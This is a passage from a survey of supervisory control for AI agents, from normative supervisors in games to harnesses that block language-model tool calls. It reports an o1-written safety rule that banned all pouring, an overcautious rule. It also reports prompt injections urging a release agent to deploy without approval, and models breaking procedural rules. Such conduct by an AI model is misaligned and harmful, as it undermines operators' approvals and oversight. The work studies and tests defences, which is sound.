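Pac-Man still ate about 43 ghosts in the 1,000 games under the simple ban. Neufeld and colleagues proved that there are only two kinds of situation in which none of his actions comply with the ban: when scared ghosts close in from both sides of a passage or corner, and when a scared ghost blocks the only way out of a dead end. Standing still does not help, because a ghost can move into Pac-Man's cell.

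The normative supervisor checks only the next action, so it does not stop Pac-Man from entering a place where he might be trapped. A classical supervisor would treat the ghosts' moves as uncontrollable and keep him out of every position where they could force a violation. It would never let him eat a power pellet if avoiding them were the only safe way to play. The normative supervisor permits more risk, but provides a way to choose an action if he does get trapped.

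The program scores each available action by assuming that the action is obligatory, counting the rules that then apply, and subtracting the number of rules that this assumption defeats. The agent chooses among the actions with the highest score. This lets the designer add norms about how to act when a violation is unavoidable. In one test, the added rule was that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, he must do so while standing still. In a trapped position where the program had previously recommended several actions, it now recommended only "stop".

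The score counts rules without weighing the harm of a violation, so it depends on how the designer writes the rules. For instance, the ban on eating ghosts is two rules, one for each colour. Two minor rules can outweigh one serious rule unless the designer chooses a different measure.

Neufeld and colleagues also recorded each violation and used the record to revise the norms. In an early test of the ban on eating blue ghosts, Pac-Man ate one without breaking any rule. He and the ghost had entered a power pellet's cell at the same moment, and the game turned the ghost blue before resolving the collision. A new norm against entering dangerous cells while a ghost was near would prevent this. The designer identified the danger by hand, after seeing what had gone wrong. A synthesis algorithm could have found it in advance, but only if its model had included the order in which the game handles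 these events.

Leaving the norms out of training caused another problem in the tests with power pellets. Pac-Man could have won without eating one, but his policy did not take the ban into account. When the normative supervisor removed his preferred move, his second choice was sometimes to stand still, and he could stay stuck until a ghost caught him.

Neufeld and colleagues argue that linear temporal logic, which shields use, cannot properly represent duties that arise from violating another duty. Automata can still enforce some such rules, such as refusing new loans to a late borrower until the penalty is paid. Defeasible deontic logic has the advantage of deriving requirements from rules, exceptions and priorities, whereas a shield's designer has to work them out beforehand. The logic can also take account of a new norm at the next step, without a new shield.

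### Learning to avoid violations

If a self-driving car plans its route without knowing that a road is private, a program that checks each action will stop it only at the entrance. If the road leading there is one-way, the car must then break the law by either entering or reversing. It could have avoided both by considering the norms when it planned the route.

In *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld (2023) therefore also uses the theorem prover during training. The agent learns two sets of values, one for its task and one for compliance, and receives a penalty in the second whenever it breaks a norm. It first selects the actions with the best compliance value and then chooses among them by task value, so the size of the penalty does not matter. In Neufeld's experiments, this training worked best when combined with checking each action at run time.

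Training alone can fail when a violation is unavoidable. In another game, a merchant collects wood and ore and carries them to a market. The norms forbid it to enter dangerous areas, but the route leads through one. They also require it to negotiate if bandits attack there, which it does by unloading its goods. The trained merchant fought instead, because every action in the dangerous area broke the first norm and received the same penalty, and fighting let it keep its goods.

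Neufeld fixes this with violation counting, which records how many norms each action breaks. Fighting breaks two norms, because the merchant is in a forbidden area and is not negotiating, while unloading breaks only one. Among actions with the same long-term compliance value, the agent now chooses those that break the fewest norms immediately, and only then considers its task. The long-term value still counts a step that breaks two norms the same as a step that breaks one, so the agent can accept a worse violation now to avoid further steps with violations later.

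The technique also required a better definition of a violation. The earlier program excluded only actions it could prove were forbidden, and it had trouble with obligations that an agent can meet in several ways. If singing also counted as negotiating, the program could derive that the merchant must both unload and sing, although it can take only one action at a time. Under the new definition, a violation occurs when the prover can derive that something is obligatory but cannot derive that it is the case. Either unloading or singing then satisfies the obligation.

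Calling the prover at every training step is slow, so a further refinement computes the counts beforehand. For every combination of facts that the norms mention, the program stores the number of violations for each action. With ten relevant facts and five actions, the table has 5,120 entries. Like a shield, this "normative filter" is ready before the agent starts, and it makes training much faster. But each entry covers only the current step, so the agent has to learn the later consequences from experience. Its estimates may be poor in situations it has rarely visited, whereas a shield's guarantee covers every state in its model. Changing a norm also requires recomputing the table and retraining the agent, so the method is less flexible than consulting the prover at each step.

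## Supervisors between a language model and its tools (2025–2026)

Shields and normative supervisors have to intercept an agent's actions before they take effect. Language models that use tools already run inside software that can do this, called a harness. The model writes a request, such as a command to run tests or transfer money, and the harness executes it and returns the result as text.

Tool calls fit supervisory control well. Each call is a discrete event with a name, so a session of calls is a string. Calls are controllable because the harness can refuse to execute them. Their outcomes, such as a failed test or a reviewer's rejection, are uncontrollable because the harness cannot prevent them. The language model is part of the plant, like any other supervised agent.

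Gu and Zhu's *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (October 2026) applies Ramadge and Wonham's theory to this setting. Its main example is an agent that plans a software patch, runs tests and a security scan, obtains a person's approval and deploys the patch. An attacker may hide an instruction to deploy immediately in text that the agent reads (prompt injection). A rule in the model's prompt is more text, which the model may not follow. A classifier can judge whether a message looks malicious, and access control can determine who may deploy at all. But Gu and Zhu point out that these defences do not track which actions have already happened and which approvals those actions have used up.

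### Approvals that an action uses up

Gu and Zhu keep this record in a Petri net. A Petri net has places, which hold marks, and transitions, which represent events. (These marks are unrelated to the marked states of an automaton.) A transition is enabled if its input places hold the marks it needs. When it fires, it removes those marks and adds marks to its output places. The net's state, called its marking, is the number of marks in each place.

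Suppose a place for unused approvals starts empty. The transition "approve" adds one mark to it, and "execute" removes one. After A approvals and E executions, the place holds A − E marks. This number cannot be negative, so executions never exceed approvals, whatever the order of events. For example, after one approval and one execution the place is empty again, and a second execution requires a second approval.

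A transition can also test for a mark without using it up, by removing it and putting it back at once. If "execute" only tested for an approval, a single approval would authorise any number of executions. For each precondition, the designer has to choose whether the transition uses up the mark or only tests for it. In the release agent's net, starting a rollout uses up the approval but only tests that no release freeze is in force.

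If the number of approvals is unlimited, no finite automaton can capture this rule, because it would need a different state for every number of unspent approvals. The Petri net needs only one place to count them. The same reasoning applies to the agent that may not spend more credits than it has earned.

A place that enforces a rule in this way is a monitor place. Monitor places can enforce any rule that sets a fixed upper limit on a weighted sum of event counts,

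η₁y₁ + η₂y₂ + … ≤ β,

where yᵢ is the number of times event i has occurred and the weights ηᵢ and the limit β are whole numbers. The place starts with β marks. Each occurrence of event i removes ηᵢ marks, or adds marks if ηᵢ is negative. A budget of 50 paid calls, for example, is a place that starts with 50 marks and loses one per call. For the approval rule, "execute" has weight 1, "approve" has weight −1, and the limit is 0.

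If all the events that remove marks are controllable, a monitor place blocks an event only when the event would break the rule. It is then maximally permissive for that rule, and the designer can construct it without searching through any states. However, it does not make the system nonblocking, because a budget can run out before the agent finishes. It also cannot stop an uncontrollable event from breaking a rule, so rules that uncontrollable events can break still require synthesis.

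Marks can also carry data. An approval can carry a digital fingerprint of the software version the reviewer approved, and "execute" can require an approval whose fingerprint matches the version it is about to run. An approval for one version then cannot authorise another, and the counting rule holds for each version separately.

### Four checks before a call runs

The harness executes a call that the language model proposes only if the call passes four checks:

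1. The interface can match the call to a controllable transition in the net.
2. A validator accepts the call's arguments, for instance by comparing them with an approved list.
3. The transition is enabled, so the marks it needs are present.
4. The supervisor permits the transition at the current marking.

If a check fails, the harness returns an error to the model. When a tool reports a result or a reviewer decides, the harness fires the matching uncontrollable transition. If the harness observes an outside event that is impossible at that point according to the net, it stops admitting calls and alerts a person, because the net may no longer describe the system.

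The last two checks do not depend on how the model phrases its request. If the place for approvals is empty, the harness blocks the deployment, whether the request came from an injected instruction or from a mistake by the model.

To synthesise the supervisor, Gu and Zhu assume that the net can reach only finitely many markings. The designer lists the forbidden markings, in which something harmful has happened, and the terminal markings, in which the run is over. A run may end because the agent has completed the task, given up or handed it to a person. Terminal markings serve as the marked states.

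The computation uses the standard fixpoint method, with markings in place of automaton states. The supervisor permits a controllable transition if it leads to a marking that remains after the deletions. Gu and Zhu adapt the classical proof that this supervisor is maximally permissive and that a safe, nonblocking supervisor exists exactly when the initial marking is not deleted.

All this happens before the agent runs, so at run time the harness only looks up the permitted transitions. For a net with q reachable markings and t transitions, finding the permitted set takes on the order of q²t steps. But q can be exponentially larger than the net, particularly if marks carry data. For a counting rule, using a monitor place instead of the synthesised supervisor avoids this problem. Gu and Zhu leave methods for large nets to future work.

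### A rollout that nobody can stop

The release agent's net has 20 places and 18 transitions. An incident can freeze releases at any time, and no release may go live during a freeze. In the simplest design, the agent starts a rollout and the deployment infrastructure completes it, which makes the release live. The agent may start a rollout only if it has approval and no freeze is in force.

This precaution is not enough, because an incident can occur after the rollout has started. The supervisor cannot prevent the incident or stop the infrastructure from completing the rollout. Every marking with a rollout in progress is therefore unsafe, so a safe supervisor must refuse every rollout, just as the purchasing agent's supervisor had to refuse every order.

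Approvals then become dead ends too, because the agent can never use them. To stay nonblocking, the supervisor would have to prevent the reviewer from approving anything. If the reviewer's decision and the test results are uncontrollable in the model, no safe, nonblocking supervisor exists.

Gu and Zhu solve this by splitting the rollout into two phases. The infrastructure first moves the release to a staging area, and a separate "publish" step makes it live. The harness can block this step, so an incident during the first phase does no harm, and the release can wait until the freeze ends. The table shows the results for five versions of the net, in all of which the reviewer's decision and the test results count as controllable.

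| Version of the net | Reachable markings | Markings the supervisor keeps | Can the agent deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phase; supervisor can stop completion; freezes never end | 27 | 22 | no |
| The same, but the agent can abort a rollout during a freeze | 28 | 25 | no |
| The same, and freezes can end | 30 | 28 | yes |
| The same, but the supervisor cannot stop completion | 30 | 24 | no |
| Two phases; supervisor cannot stop completion | 32 | 30 | yes |

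The first two versions fail because a freeze that never ends can leave the agent with an approval it cannot use. The third and fourth versions have the same places and transitions and differ only in whether completion is controllable. A designer who wrongly declared completion controllable would get a supervisor that permits rollouts and a safety proof that does not apply to the real system.

With two phases, the supervisor removes only the two forbidden markings. This still works if the reviewer's decision and the test results are uncontrollable. In this example, safe deployment therefore requires a step the harness can still block after the rollout has begun.

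### When a refused model asks again

In the classical theory, a blocked event does not occur, but a language model whose tool call is blocked receives an error and may propose the same call again or try another. Each attempt requires another run of the model (an inference call), which takes time and money. Gu and Zhu show that a maximally permissive supervisor can make this time and expense much greater than necessary.

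In the paper's example, an agent can go directly from the start to its goal or enter a room first. From the room it can leave for the goal or cause a fault, which the norm forbids. The room itself is safe, so the maximally permissive supervisor lets the agent enter and blocks only the fault. A stricter supervisor that keeps the agent out of the room is also safe and nonblocking.

Suppose that, at the start, the model proposes entering the room with probability a and going directly to the goal otherwise. In the room, it proposes the fault with probability b and leaving otherwise. The expected numbers of inference calls are as follows:

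- Under the maximally permissive supervisor, the first call always succeeds. With probability a it takes the agent into the room, where the model needs 1/(1 − b) further calls on average before it proposes leaving. The total is 1 + a/(1 − b).
- Under the stricter supervisor, the model stays at the start until it proposes going directly to the goal, which takes 1/(1 − a) calls.

The table gives the results for a = 0.2 and b = 0.9.

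| | Maximally permissive | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calls | 3 | 1.25 |
| Expected refusals | 1.8 | 0.25 |
| Chance of not finishing within ten calls | 7.7% | about 1 in 10 million |

When every call counts toward the cost, the stricter supervisor has the lower cost whenever b is greater than a. The ratio between the two costs grows without limit as b approaches 1. An injected instruction that repeatedly leads the model to request the forbidden action could bring b close to 1.

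A maximally permissive supervisor never rules out the best policy for a learning agent, but this helps only if the agent can find that policy. A learning agent would learn that entering the room wastes calls and stop doing it. In Gu and Zhu's model, the proposal probabilities are fixed, so only the supervisor can prevent the waste.

Gu and Zhu derive a rule for doing this at the lowest possible cost. Let J(M) be the smallest expected cost of finishing from marking M under any safe, nonblocking supervisor. When every call costs 1, the supervisor refuses an otherwise permitted action exactly when the action would raise J. In the example, J is 10 in the room and 1.25 at the start, so the supervisor refuses entry. If only refusals have a cost, it refuses an action when the action would raise J by more than 1. They prove that this threshold rule gives the most permissive of the least costly supervisors.

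The rule needs an estimate of how likely the model is to propose each action. The rule only removes actions from the maximally permissive supervisor, so a wrong estimate cannot make the system unsafe, but it can make the agent need many more calls. If the true probabilities are a = 0.99 and b = 0.01 and the designer estimates them as 0.5 and 0.99, the rule selects the stricter supervisor, and the agent needs 100 calls on average instead of 2.

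A more serious limitation is the assumption that the probabilities depend only on the current marking and stay the same after a refusal. Gu and Zhu acknowledge that a real model may change its proposals, repeat the refused call or abandon the task. Suppose a model with a = 0.2 and b = 0.9 repeats any refused call forever. It then fails 20% of the time under the stricter supervisor and 18% of the time under the maximally permissive one, so the stricter supervisor no longer has an advantage. The cost results also assume that the harness does not give the model a list of the actions the supervisor permits. With such a list, the model could choose among them.

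The same rule can determine the order of two tasks. The release agent may run its tests and its security scan in either order. In Gu and Zhu's illustration, the model asks to deploy too early with probability h when the tests have run but the scan has not. The threshold rule requires the scan to go first if h exceeds 43/60, or about 72%, and a single monitor place can enforce this order. At h = 0.9, early requests add an average of 4.4 refusals under the maximally permissive supervisor, but forcing the scan first reduces this to 1.2. These figures are exact for the probabilities that Gu and Zhu chose, which they did not measure on a real model.

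### What the proofs cover

The results on counting, maximal permissiveness and the threshold rule are proved mathematically. Safety holds for every sequence of proposals and outside events in the net, but the cost results also depend on the assumptions about the model's proposals. The findings about the release agent were computed exactly on its net.

Gu and Zhu used a script for their prompt-injection experiment and did not test a live language model. The script normally proposed the correct next step, but it proposed starting a rollout immediately with a probability that they varied from 0 to 50%. It also proposed a legitimate step too early 15% of the time. They ran 10,000 episodes for each setting and compared the harness against no protection and against a simulated classifier.

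Even without injections, about 15% of the episodes with no protection or only the classifier ended in an unauthorised deployment, because the script sometimes started the rollout too early. The harness allowed no unauthorised deployments at any injection rate. This follows from the net, since the place for approvals was empty, so the experiment illustrates the proof but adds no evidence for it. The script also completed every task under the harness, although the harness refused about 1.5 harmless proposals per episode. However, the script always continued after a refusal, which a real model might not do.

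A proof about a net applies to the running system only if the two correspond. Gu and Zhu state four assumptions that guarantee this:

1. The net's initial marking correctly describes the system when the agent starts.
2. Every action and event changes the net in the same way as it changes the system, so the two stay in agreement.
3. Every unsafe state of the system corresponds to a forbidden marking.
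4. Every consequential action goes through the harness, and the harness learns of every relevant outside event.

They prove that, under these assumptions, a supervisor that is safe on the net also keeps the running system safe, and they give examples to show that the theorem needs all four. The designer has to ensure the first and third when building the net. Operators can help satisfy the fourth by isolating the agent and keeping the credentials for its tools in a trusted component, but other systems still have to report incidents on time. Gu and Zhu consider the interface that matches calls to transitions the most error-prone part.

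The guarantee covers which actions occur, in what order and how often, but not the content of a permitted call, such as the quality of the code in an approved patch. The validator, the tests and the human reviewer have to check the content, and Gu and Zhu do not analyse how well they do so.

### Rules checked while the agent runs

Most tools for constraining language model agents check rules at run time without synthesising a supervisor. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. One rule, triggered before a bank transfer, asks the user to confirm if the recipient is not a family member. Rules can also stop the agent, execute a chosen action or ask the model to re-examine its plan. Evaluating a rule's conditions takes about 1 to 3 milliseconds.

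Wang and colleagues wrote rules by hand for 25 kinds of risky code and tested each kind with 30 cases. The agent tried to run a program in 422 of the 750 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. The researchers found that the agent's code in two categories, which account for 58 of the unflagged programs, did not contain the flaw in question. The rules flagged 91% of the rest. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs themselves and let 58 run because they judged them harmless.

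In tests with a household robot, hand-written rules eliminated all hazardous actions in ten categories, but the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. People wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks, so the result provides little evidence about hazards that nobody has described.

Wang and colleagues also asked OpenAI's model o1 to write rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. One rule, meant to prevent harmful spills, banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant.

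*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025) estimates the risk of future violations. It records an agent's past runs, reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, and learns the probabilities of moving from one situation to another. At run time, it estimates the probability that the agent will stay safe and intervenes if this falls below a threshold. For example, it can warn a household agent that is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on.

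They tested this on household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model. Without monitoring, 40.6% of runs were unsafe. The table shows the effects of the threshold and the type of intervention.

| Intervention | Threshold for the probability of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
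| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the model in its prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

A warning does not make a violation impossible, because the language model can still continue. Stopping the agent prevented more violations, but at the strictest threshold it also kept the agent from completing most tasks. Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun learned each model from only 30 runs, although they calculate that guaranteeing its accuracy for household agents takes at least 530. They also report early warnings of traffic violations, but from tests on a driving system without a language model. In those tests, a threshold of 0.3 gave no false alarms on safe drives, while 0.5 gave false alarms on 75% of them.

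Checking rules about the order of actions requires a record of the session. The method in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, by Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), checks such rules while the model is generating its output. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) explain that this method passes the tool calls made so far to a logical solver at each new call, and needs control over the individual pieces of text the model produces.

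ContrAgent works at the boundary between the model and its tools, so it does not need access to the model's internals. Each rule is a contract with an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee about its behaviour, both written in a version of linear temporal logic for finite sequences. A contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and guarantee that the agent never issues a refund before an approval. ContrAgent translates contracts into automata that check each tool call before it runs. It keeps the automata finite by recording quantities such as the number of calls in separate counters.

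If a contract requires a particular call next, ContrAgent rejects every other call. It cannot force the model to make that call, just as a classical supervisor cannot force an event. For an obligation with no deadline, it reminds the model at the end of the session and records a violation if the obligation remains unmet.

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement with Gemini 2.5 Flash on customer-service tasks in seven domains. The written procedures allowed the requested action in some tasks and forbade it in others.

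| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the procedures | 91% | 32% |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The difference was larger for complicated procedures. With ten or more constraints, the model with the procedures in its prompt completed only 18% of permitted tasks, while ContrAgent completed at least 77% at every level of complexity. With a weaker model, prompting blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, but ContrAgent still blocked 98%. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent derives from, so an independent test would be useful.

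ContrAgent was also tested by replaying recorded prompt-injection attacks on 22 language models. With contracts written without knowledge of the attacks, it reduced their overall success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Contracts learned from the same attacks used in the test reduced the rate to 1.7%, but this result does not show how well the method handles new attacks. A replay also cannot show how a model would have responded to a refusal.

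The same contracts can evaluate finished sessions. In recorded customer-service conversations, Claude 3.7 succeeded in all four attempts at 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but it never completed all four attempts at a task without breaking a procedural rule. In at least 97% of its successful conversations, it addressed the user and called a tool in the same turn, which the policies forbade. In a raw count of violations, this has the same weight as a refund without approval.

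### What synthesis adds

A run-time rule prevents only what its author thought to forbid. In the release agent's one-phase design, the obvious rule is to start a rollout only when no freeze is in force. Even if the agent always obeys this rule, a release can still go live during a freeze, because an incident may occur after the rollout starts and nothing can then stop the rollout. The rule's author would have to notice this problem, whereas synthesis derives it from the model and shows that no set of rules can make the design both safe and useful.

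The *ProbGuard* system also predicts what may happen later, but it does so from past runs. If none of the 30 runs contained an incident, the data provide no evidence of how often incidents occur. Synthesis accounts for every incident the model allows, however rare. Its guarantee is therefore stronger, but it can rule out actions whose risk most people would accept.

Synthesis can also find conflicts that checking the rules alone would miss. Xiao and colleagues check whether at least one sequence of calls could satisfy all the contracts. Rules that pass this test can still trap an agent, as conflicting modular supervisors can. A single synthesised supervisor would block the choice that leads to the trap.

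These advantages require a model of everything the agent and its environment can do. A company can write one for a fixed workflow such as releasing software, but this is much harder for a general assistant with hundreds of tools. Run-time rules need only a description of the relevant calls and can work unchanged with different language models. The two methods can be combined. In Gu and Zhu's harness, the validator could apply hand-written rules to the arguments of each call while the supervisor controls the order and number of calls.
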